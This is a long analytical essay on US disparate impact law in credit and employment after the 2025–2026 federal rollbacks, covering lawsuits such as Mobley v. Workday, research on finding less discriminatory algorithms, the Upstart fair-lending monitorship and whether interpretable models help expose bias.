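The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate. Since 1977 its main regulation, Regulation B, had recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice with unequal effects could break the law unless it met a business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule abolishing the test, effective 21 July. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) described the test as a tool for weeding out "unintended bias", and lenders no longer have to fear CFPB action over such bias.

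The new rule does not legalise masking. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the deliberate use of proxies remains illegal. The official commentary, as quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, still covers neutral criteria that are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group. The word "applied" could matter. A bank that chose postcode innocently but kept it because a manager was glad to have fewer Black customers would break the rule, while a bank that kept it only for accuracy probably would not.

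The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban used to cover acts and practices, but now covers only statements, including images. Decisions about where to advertise or open a branch will not by themselves count as discouragement, according to Cooley. NCLC expects lenders to exclude more people from online advertising as a result. Advertisements delivered by Facebook's system had already missed some groups without containing any discouraging words.

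The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation. Borrowers and tenants could still sue if the repeal became final, because the Supreme Court decided in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims. The Act covers mortgages, so someone denied a mortgage can bring such a claim, while someone denied a car loan may not be able to.

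The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported. In February 2026 its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. The office replied on 9 June that they were not. It also criticized the EEOC's regulations encouraging affirmative action. The law firm Ogletree reports that the agency has submitted a proposal to rescind its 1979 affirmative action rule.

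The agencies have changed much more than the courts or Congress have.

| Law | What federal agencies did | Can people still sue over unintended bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Justice Department rescinded its impact regulations, December 2025 | No, not since a 2001 ruling |
| ECOA (credit) | CFPB abolished the effects test, effective July 2026 | Disputed; the Supreme Court has never decided |
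| Fair Housing Act (housing and mortgages) | HUD proposed repealing its regulation, January 2026 | Yes, under a 2015 ruling |
| Title VII (employment) | Office of Legal Counsel rejected the EEOC's guidelines, June 2026 | Yes, under the statute |

### Does disparate impact force employers to count by race?

The Office of Legal Counsel accepts a narrower form of disparate impact. It argues that unequal results should lead to liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it would change each of the three steps of the disparate impact test to achieve this.

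At the first step, applicants would have to set out facts showing that a specific practice caused the disparity before their case could begin. At the second, the employer would need only a rational business purpose, and courts would presume that requirements such as background checks and aptitude tests relate to the job. At the third, the alternative would have to be equally effective and no more costly or burdensome, and the employer would win if the cost was reasonably debatable.

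The employer with the ten-mile limit would face little legal risk, because keeping staff is a rational purpose and asking every applicant about travel plans adds some expense. The change to the first step would probably do the most to protect employers that use complex software, because rejected applicants rarely know which variable counted against them. It would also put American law directly at odds with *Essop*.

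The reason for these changes is constitutional. The office reasons that if employers can lose a lawsuit because their results are unequal, they will protect themselves by adjusting the results, which means making decisions by race. The government may not order employers to discriminate, so, it argues, the government may not pressure them to do so either. The office adds that this pressure is constant because almost every job requirement has some unequal effect on some group.

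The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. Justice Scalia wrote separately that disparate impact puts "a racial thumb on the scales", and predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether it was constitutional. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

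Pauline Kim, who wrote *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, and Olatunde Johnson responded to the office in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, because its text targets arbitrary and unjustified barriers. They also argue that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and they point out that Congress wrote the standard into the statute and courts have applied it for decades.

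NWLC objects to the office's use of precedent. *Callais* was about voting rights, not employment. The office also draws on *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that Congress partly rejected in 1991 by making employers prove their business justification.

*Ricci* supports each side in part. It shows that one employer, a city, felt the pressure the office describes and gave in to it. But the city lost because it had no strong basis in evidence for believing the exam was illegal. Existing law already punishes an employer that discards a fair test to improve its racial figures. One city's decision is also weak evidence that the doctrine compels discrimination in general. Kim and Johnson are well supported on that point, although a lack of evidence does not show that employers rarely make less visible adjustments.

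The office's reasoning would have odd results for companies that try to correct their own software. The office maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. No court has gone this far, but on a strict reading of the opinion, a white applicant who lived near the workplace might complain about Evolv's decision to stop considering commuting distance, because the company acted out of concern about racial segregation.

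The Justice Department's opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. The department told businesses that using job-related tests would not violate Title VII simply because the results differed between groups. That may reassure businesses about federal enforcement, but National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive. The opinion also expressly excludes age discrimination, where the constitutional problem does not arise in the same way.

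### The lawsuits over the new rules

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB over its credit rule on 27 May 2026 in Washington, D.C. They argue that ECOA itself allows impact claims, so the agency had no power to abolish them. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). It has been in force since July. The two sides are due to finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027.

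The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center, which announced the suit in the press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

The main question in both cases is what the statute means. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for wording about the consequences of an action rather than the state of mind behind it, and found some in the Fair Housing Act. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and Consumer Finance Monitor thinks the Supreme Court may well find this wording insufficient. NCLC answers that Congress modelled ECOA on *Griggs* and amended it several times without objecting to the effects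 test.

A 2024 ruling, *Loper Bright*, adds uncertainty because it requires courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The CFPB's new reading therefore gets no automatic deference, but neither does the regulation it replaced, which had been in place for nearly fifty years and which the plaintiffs would have liked to rely on.

Some states have moved in the other direction. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on 15 December 2025, covering employment, housing, home lending and other areas. State officials have said its provisions on automated decision-making tools apply to lending. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Massachusetts had already used state law against Earnest's student-loan models.

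On 3 September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association, represented by lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation, challenged New Jersey's regulation in court. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarises the complaint. The association says that, under the rule, a claimant can use national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large. It says that in housing and lending the business must also prove that there was no less discriminatory way to reach the same goal, which reverses the usual burden at the third step of a disparate-impact case. It argues that lenders could safely avoid liability only by considering race, which federal law forbids.

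This is the same argument the Office of Legal Counsel made, applied to a stricter rule. It is stronger here if the association describes the rule correctly, because a lender might have to answer for disparities that do not exist among its own applicants. But the description comes from the association's own complaint, and no judge had ruled on it when Romero reported the case.

### Mobley v. Workday

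The most important American test of disparate impact in automated hiring is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to sort job applications. The case does not depend on any federal agency. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

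Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, so Mobley first had to show that anti-discrimination law applied to it. Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others to its software. She distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet, which only carries out the employer's instructions. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which made it plausible that no person had looked at his application.

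The ruling matters because several companies often share responsibility for such software. If both the employer and its agent are liable, neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 and let the disparate impact claims continue. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, the main part of the case would have ended there. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. Workday had told the court that its customers' systems rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

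On 22 June 2026, less than two weeks after the Office of Legal Counsel published its opinion, Lin rejected most of Workday's objections to an expanded complaint. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin found California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

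Disability claims are well suited to challenging unintended proxies because the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless those criteria relate to the job. For example, someone who spent a year in hospital has a gap in their employment history, and a model can learn to penalise gaps without any information about health.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so none of these rulings establishes that Workday's software is biased. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the software rejected people as they describe, that employers delegated those decisions to it, and that a particular feature or the process as a whole put older, Black, female or disabled applicants at a disadvantage. Workday can then try to justify what its software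 does.

Workday denies the allegations. It says that its technology considers only qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability", that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that it does not make hiring decisions. The first point would be a strong answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it is a weak answer to a claim of disparate impact because the technology could still rely on proxies for those traits. The test results could be much more persuasive if they show what Workday says they do.

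### What happens when only intent counts

Where claimants must prove intent, the scale of the harm makes little difference. Under such a law, the Black patients whom the health-care scores ranked too low would probably have no remedy. The applicants whom iTutorGroup's rule rejected would have a strong case, even though there were far fewer of them.

Under a rule that requires intent, evidence of what an organisation knew matters far more, although knowledge alone does not prove intent. Consider three banks that use the same formula, which includes postcode, and have the same selection-rate ratio. The first chose postcode to keep Black customers out, the second never tested its effect, and the third read an analyst's warning but kept postcode for accuracy. All three would have to justify the formula under disparate impact, but only the first is clearly liable under an intent-only rule. A claimant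 can identify that bank only from emails, minutes, test reports and the order in which they were written. A court can compel a bank to hand over such documents, but usually only after the claimant has produced enough evidence for the case to proceed.

Requiring proof of intent gives organisations a reason not to test for bias. A bank that never compares its approvals by race creates no report for a claimant to find. Disparate impact liability encourages testing, because ignorance is no defence and early testing lets the bank fix a problem before anyone sues. Many American lenders still face this liability under state law and the Fair Housing Act, so they would be unwise to stop testing. But a lender that accepts the Office of Legal Counsel's view may worry about acting on the results, since a change made for racial reasons could lead to a discrimination claim from applicants it disadvantages.

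The office does leave claimants one way to use an employer's outcomes as evidence of its purpose. If the employer refuses an alternative that works equally well, costs no more and has less unequal effects, the office accepts that a court may suspect a pretext. The employer's own test files will often contain the best evidence that such an alternative existed.

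## Is bias still inadvertent when a fairer model was available?

Developers can nearly always build many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. Computer scientists call this *model multiplicity*. A bank whose model turns away many creditworthy Black applicants may still say that it regrets the result but that accuracy requires it. This defence assumes that there is one best model for predicting default, so any fairer model must be less accurate.

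Suppose ten people from group A and ten from group B apply for loans of the same size. Six people in group A and five in group B would repay. The bank can choose between two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Group B approved | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Approved, but would default | 2, both in A | 2, one in each group |
| Refused, but would repay | 2, both in B | 2, one in each group |
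| Correct predictions | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.375 | 0.83 |

With either model, the bank makes 11 loans, loses money on two and misses two good customers. It has no commercial reason to prefer Model 1, whose mistakes all favour group A.

There are 4,845 ways to distribute four mistakes among 20 people. Real models can't produce most of these patterns, because they treat people with the same inputs alike, but they can produce many. Training involves random choices, such as which records to hold back for testing, and design choices, such as which variables to include. Changing any of these can alter individual predictions while barely affecting overall accuracy.

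*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. "Almost always" is a judgement based on experiments, which have repeatedly found large sets of equally accurate models. A developer who looks only at accuracy is very unlikely to pick the fairest of them by chance.

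Black and colleagues argue that the law should require firms to search for a fairer model before using one in decisions about jobs, housing or credit. A firm would collect or estimate data on applicants' demographic groups, compare selection rates, try changes at each stage of development and adopt a fairer model if it performed as well. It would also record why it stopped searching. In court, a firm that had not made a reasonable search would fail to justify its model. At present, the claimant usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Black and colleagues would shift more of this burden to the firm because its developers already train and compare candidate models, while a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the computing power. No court had considered such a duty when they wrote.

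Barocas, a co-author, had earlier warned with Selbst of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The two positions are compatible if that trade-off applies only to models already close to the best possible, which most are not. A bank that deployed Model 1 without looking for Model 2 did not aim to harm group B, but it can't claim that accuracy required the harm.

### How much room there is

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a model has to be before equal selection rates must cost the firm anything. They measure a model's value to the firm as

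utility = share of good borrowers approved − λ × share of bad borrowers approved

where λ is the weight the firm gives to avoiding bad loans. A perfect model has a utility of 1. If a larger share of group 1 than of group 2 would repay, it also has unequal approval rates. The highest utility possible with equal rates is

1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each group that would repay. For the 20 loan applicants, with λ set at 1, the result is 1 − (10 ÷ 11) × 0.1, or 0.91. The bank would reach it by approving everybody who would repay except one person from group A. Models 1 and 2 both have a utility of 0.60, so a bank using either could not argue that equal rates were mathematically impossible.

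The formula assumes the bank knows who will repay. It refutes the claim that no fairer model can exist, but doesn't help anyone find one. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the fairest model is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But a firm with full information about its applicants could quickly find a model that is nearly as fair. They suggest that if a claimant finds a much fairer model, the firm probably did not search thoroughly.

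Claimants could also abuse a badly written test. Suppose a court asks only for accuracy on the bank's old files and equal approval rates among its recent applicants. A rule that approves only the people in the old files who repaid, plus every recent applicant, would pass but be useless to the bank. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original model, with significantly lower disparity, on people neither side has seen. Deciding what can reasonably be expected requires judgement, especially when one model is much more complex than the other.

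They would also judge a firm's past conduct by the data it had before launch. If two models looked equally fair then, a claimant who later identifies the fairer one has not shown that the firm did anything wrong. Evidence gathered after launch may still be a good reason to switch models.

### Whether the gains last

Laufer and colleagues tested a common objection, that a model chosen because it looks fair on one set of data may be no fairer on the next. They used two public datasets: Adult, which comes from American census records and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000, and German Credit, which is used to predict who is creditworthy. They generated alternatives by retraining the same kind of model on a random resample of the training data or with a different random seed. They chose whichever of 100 models had the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, then measured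 its gap on another. They repeated this 2,000 times and compared the chosen model's gap with the average of the 100.

| Data and type of model | What varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Adult, logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Adult, random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 |
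| Adult, random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| German Credit, all types | Either | −1.4 to +0.2 (not significant) | −0.006 to +0.003 (not significant) |

The gains lasted on the Adult data, though most were small, and the random forests became slightly more useful as well as fairer. The gains did not reliably last on German Credit, which has far fewer records and had little disparity to begin with. The objection therefore applies to some searches, and a firm can check whether it applies to its own by holding back some data.

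The chosen model was often not the fairest of the 100 on new data. It was the fairest 73% of the time with decision trees on Adult, 30% to 37% with random forests, and less than 2% on German Credit. A firm that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms simply for considering and rejecting one.

### When a firm can stop

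Critics in the lending industry complain that a search could go on for ever, because the next model might always be fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping. The firm trains models one after another, considers only those accurate enough to use, and keeps the fairest so far. It stops when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The firm doesn't know the expected improvement, but it can calculate a ceiling:

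expected improvement ≤ current gap × p

p = 1 − ((t − 1) ÷ 0.05 + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

The current gap appears in the bound because the gap can't shrink by more than its own size. The other term, p, caps the chance that the next model will beat the best of the t models so far. Under a fairly mild assumption about measurement error, the bound holds with 95% confidence no matter when the firm stops. If the best model leaves a gap of 10 percentage points, one more model would reduce it by at most 0.7 points on average after 100 models, and at most 0.1 points after 1,000.

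Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult dataset, 2018 employment data from Alabama and 2017 mortgage applications from New York. They used three types of model and trained 5,000 models on each sample of 3,000 records. The fairest and least fair models often differed by about 20 percentage points in their selection-rate gaps, but usually by less than five in accuracy. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Because the ceiling is conservative, following the rule generally meant training tens more models than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data.

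They estimate that training their roughly four million models would cost about $165 on rented computers. A real lender may train on millions of records, so each model would cost more, and the models would probably vary less. A bank might therefore gain less from retraining than the experiments suggest. But retraining is only one part of a search for a fairer model. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the Black share of top-scoring patients by changing the target variable, which retraining the model to predict health care cost would not have done.

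An outsider can also use this framework to work out the most a firm could have valued a smaller gap, based on when it stopped training models. A firm that could train models for a fraction of a cent each but stopped after three would need to justify stopping so early.

### Claimants with little data

Until the law requires firms to search, a claimant has to show that a fairer model was available, often without access to the firm's own model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to do this without rebuilding it. For every size of gap between groups, there is a lowest error that a model can achieve, and these points form a curve. If the firm's model lies well above the curve, a fairer model with the same error was possible. The claimant's expert trains small models on a small sample of the firm's data, fits the curve and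 extrapolates it to a model as large as the firm's:

lowest error = f(gap) + C ÷ N^α + C ÷ D^β

N is the size of the model and D is the number of training records. The function f has four unknown constants, which brings the total to seven, so seven small models could in principle be enough. The firm would have to disclose N and D, and provide test data and a sample of its training data, but it could keep the model secret.

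Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records. They trained models with 100 penalties for unequal treatment, three times each, and the curves fitted the results well, though not perfectly. However, several sets of constants fitted the same results, so an opposing expert would ask which set is correct. The method is promising, but it needs a test on real hiring or lending data. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court might not accept such a curve as proof, though it could still help a claimant obtain access to the model.

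### What lenders count as equally good

The most detailed public record of a lender's search for a fairer model concerns Upstart, the AI lending marketplace that employs Sharma. In 2020 the CFPB required Upstart to research less discriminatory models that would meet its business needs. That year, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, objected to Upstart's use of applicants' education data. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint a law firm as an independent monitor.

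*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report by the monitor, Relman Colfax, found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. That was low enough to trigger a search for a fairer model, although no single variable appeared to be a close proxy for race. The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and training settings, and judged them by the company's own measure of error, whose details are confidential.

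To decide which alternatives were as good as Upstart's model, the monitor looked at how much this measure varied when Upstart tested its model on different parts of its data. The standard error of the average was 10 points. Because Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, the monitor treated any alternative within 10 points as good enough, and two alternatives stood out.

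| Compared with Upstart's model | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Selection-rate ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 0.90 |

The monitor would probably have recommended the milder alternative, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same approach to future models, with a margin based on the uncertainty of the model in use at the time. Upstart refused, and the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the monitor and Upstart never agreed.

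Upstart said the monitor's alternative would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models. Upstart depends on money from lenders and investors, who care a great deal about accuracy. Its own method tests both models on the same batches of borrowers and measures the difference in each batch. This is the better way to compare their accuracy, because a difficult batch affects both models.

The monitor asked whether the difference was large enough to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. Relman Colfax interpreted this cautiously, partly because later data had influenced which variables the alternative used. The profit estimates support Upstart's position, but they assume that its existing model predicts perfectly, which makes any alternative look worse.

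The milder alternative predicted default practically as well as Upstart's model, but a model that is equally accurate on one measure can still be worse in other ways. Upstart also has to predict who will repay early, because early repayment affects what lenders earn. A firm can address this by comparing models on everything that matters to its business, as the monitor did. The monitor also checked for harm to other people, and would not have recommended a model that created a significant new disparity for another group.

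Some lenders are less strict than Upstart about lost performance. Relman Colfax describes firms that consider a model acceptable if its performance falls by no more than 5% on later data, and apply the same limit to less discriminatory alternatives. A firm that accepts a 5% fall in routine monitoring can't plausibly reject a fairer model for the same loss. Regulators have been less consistent. Hays and colleagues note that the federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs, but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

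The choice of standard can decide the outcome of a search in advance. Developers tune the existing model to do well on a particular measure, so most alternatives will be at least slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax found such trade-offs common and warned that a firm insisting on exactly equal performance would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Black and colleagues are more optimistic and present the monitorship as a successful search, but Upstart never used the promising model it found.

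Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations. It tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternatives when a group's selection-rate ratio falls below 0.90. Because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. The company says its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

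### Whether a firm may choose a model by its group effects

If the bank switched from Model 1 to Model 2, it would refuse at least two people in group A whom Model 1 would have approved. They could sue, arguing that the bank chose the model because of its effect on their group. Cen and colleagues cite research suggesting that fear of such lawsuits, especially since *Ricci*, discourages employers from looking for alternatives. The Office of Legal Counsel's view that a neutral change made for racial reasons is intentional discrimination can only add to that fear.

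The best reply is that a firm comparing models before launch is still designing its test, and no applicant has yet earned a result under Model 1. In *Ricci*, the city acted only after its firefighters had taken the exam. The Supreme Court said in the same case that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. The retraining methods that Laufer and colleagues tested also need group membership only to compare finished models, not to score anyone.

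This reply is strong when the models are equally good, because nobody in group A has a better claim to Model 1 than to any of its equivalents. It weakens as the fairer model becomes less accurate, since the firm is then giving up accuracy to change the results for a group. The Office of Legal Counsel's position is also hard to apply to equally good models, because a firm could be suspected of a pretext if it refuses the fairer one and sued if it adopts it.

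### When inadvertent bias becomes tolerated

An organization can tolerate bias only if it knows the bias exists. A bank that never compared its approval rates across groups has been careless rather than tolerant, even if retraining its model once would have produced a fairer one. But if its managers avoided the comparison because they expected it to show bias, their ignorance is hard to distinguish from tolerance.

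If the bank has seen the gap and doesn't look for a fairer model, it is choosing to tolerate the bias, because it knows that such a model probably exists and that looking usually takes little effort. This is even clearer if its own tests have found a fairer model that performs equally well and it keeps the old one. If it can give no business reason for keeping the old model, a court might begin to suspect that the bias is designed.

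A bank that searches properly and finds no fairer model that performs as well also knowingly keeps the remaining gap. By the strict definition it is tolerating the bias, but it can defend its decision for as long as the evidence supports it. If new data reveal a fairer model a year later, the bank was not at fault for missing it earlier, but it would be at fault for ignoring it at the next update.

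Upstart is harder to classify. It knew about the disparity, paid attention to it and changed many of its practices. Whether it tolerated avoidable bias depends on whether a model 4.8 points worse on Upstart's measure of error is equally good, and no court has ruled on that.

To tell these firms apart, an investigator needs to know which models each one trained, what it measured and when. A firm can have all of this on file, but none of it is in the model it deploys.

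## What do the code, inputs and weights reveal?

Even without a firm's emails and test reports, an investigator can learn a good deal from the model itself.

Bias is easiest to find when it is written as an explicit rule. A programmer with access to iTutorGroup's code could probably have found its alleged age limits in minutes.

A list of input variables can also raise suspicion, and people need no statistical training to question why a variable is included. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet and a short program to estimate the fraud risk of people on benefits. People with high scores often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how investigative journalists obtained the software and reconstructed the calculation. The risk indicators included working as a taxi driver,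 living in a low-income neighbourhood and level of education.

Disclosing the target variable can be just as useful. Anyone who knew that Impact Pro predicted medical costs could have asked, without seeing the weights, whether cost was a good measure of need. Confirming the problem, however, required patients' medical records.

### The same rule in two towns

Suppose a lender publishes its whole decision system, a one-line rule that approves anyone with an income of 40,000 or more. It uses the rule in two towns.

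| | Group A with 40,000 or more | Group B with 40,000 or more | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Second town | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The code is identical in both towns, so nobody can tell from the code alone whether the lender approves the two groups at different rates. The difference comes from residents' incomes. An advantage of publishing the rule is that an outsider who knows local incomes by group can calculate the ratio of 0.5 before the lender makes any decisions.

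To justify the rule, the lender would need repayment records showing that people who earn less than 40,000 default much more often; the ratio alone is not enough. The code also doesn't show why somebody chose 40,000, just as a bank's formula doesn't show why it includes postcode.

### Why a weight can mislead

Real models have more than one input, and when inputs are correlated, each weight is a poor guide to the effect of its input. Suppose that in a bank's past files everyone who rents lives in a flat, and everyone who owns a home lives in a house. The bank could arrive at any of three scorecards, in which more points mean more risk.

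| | Points for renting | Points for living in a flat | Total for a tenant in a flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Scorecard 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Scorecard 3 | 30 | −20 | 10 |

Each person in the files gets the same score from all three scorecards. But a reader of the third would conclude that the bank favours people who live in flats. If most members of a minority rent flats, the −20 looks like a concession to them, although each of these tenants gets ten extra points of risk. The scorecards differ only for people unlike those in the files, such as a tenant in a house, who would get 10, 0 or 30 points.

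Real inputs rarely match this perfectly, but when inputs are closely correlated, a small change in the training data can move a lot of weight from one to another. A single weight is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a group.

Each weight in a scorecard applies to a named fact about the applicant. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's language models, has millions or billions of weights. Most of them connect one internal number to another, and the effect of each depends on many of the rest. At one weight a second, reading a million weights would take about 12 days and reading a billion about 32 years, and the reader would still not know how the model treats women. Researchers can learn what parts of a network do by experimenting on it as it runs, which is a form of testing rather than reading the weights. Kroll and colleagues warn that even experts who pool their efforts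 may fail to discover overt special treatment of certain people.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions with serious consequences should rely on *interpretable* models, which are simple or structured enough for people to follow, instead of *black boxes*. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

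Rudin says it is a myth that simple models are less accurate, at least for data in which each column means something, such as age or number of missed payments. Her best-known evidence is a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms also leave more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

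Being able to read a model can help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading its models, noticing false assumptions and correcting the data.

Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), such a rule would probably mean that organisations rarely, if ever, used black boxes for these decisions. It resembles the duty to search for a less discriminatory model, since both require the organisation to show that it looked for something better. Rudin sees commercial interest as the main obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits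 if three published rules predicted equally well.

Rudin's case is strong for credit, benefits and bail, where most of the data comes in tables. It is weaker for photographs, where she acknowledges that neural networks perform much better, and probably also for CVs and other free text.

A model that people can read may still be unfair. Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all her datasets, so her three rules could produce unequal results in the same way as the income rule. She is surely right in her more limited claim that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model.

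People do not always make good use of what they can see about a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments in which several thousand participants used a model's predictions to price apartments. Participants who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its sizeable mistakes. Those who saw the most information did worst on several measures, possibly because it overloaded them. These results are evidence against assuming that a loan officer who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. They may not apply to an investigator looking for discrimination, who has a different task and more time and motivation.

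### Whether accountability needs the source code

Kroll and colleagues argue that relying on source code is often not enough, partly because experts miss errors in it. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that affected most internet users, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. It went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that kind of error missed it.

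Publishing a program also does not prove that an organisation used it. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US diversity visa lottery, in which a computer picks applicants at random. Even if the published code is flawless, a losing applicant cannot tell whether it produced the result or an official rigged it, because running the lottery again gives different winners. Systems that keep learning may also have changed by the time anyone has analysed the published version.

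The argument's other half is that seeing the code is often unnecessary. Besides committing to a program in advance, an organisation can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lender could prove that it applied the same secret formula to every applicant. Kroll and colleagues call this consistency "procedural regularity", and say clearly that it does not make the formula good policy. The income rule would pass such a test in both towns. Kim similarly objected that fixing constraints on a decision process in advance cannot guarantee that the process is free of bias.

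Access to code still helps, because a tester who can see it knows which inputs are worth trying. Kroll and colleagues rank testing from the outside, using only inputs and outputs, as the least powerful way to examine software. In a later article, *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejected the idea that software makes decisions impossible to understand and argued that algorithms are "fundamentally understandable". He and his earlier co-authors also pointed out that using a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision, for which somebody can be held responsible.

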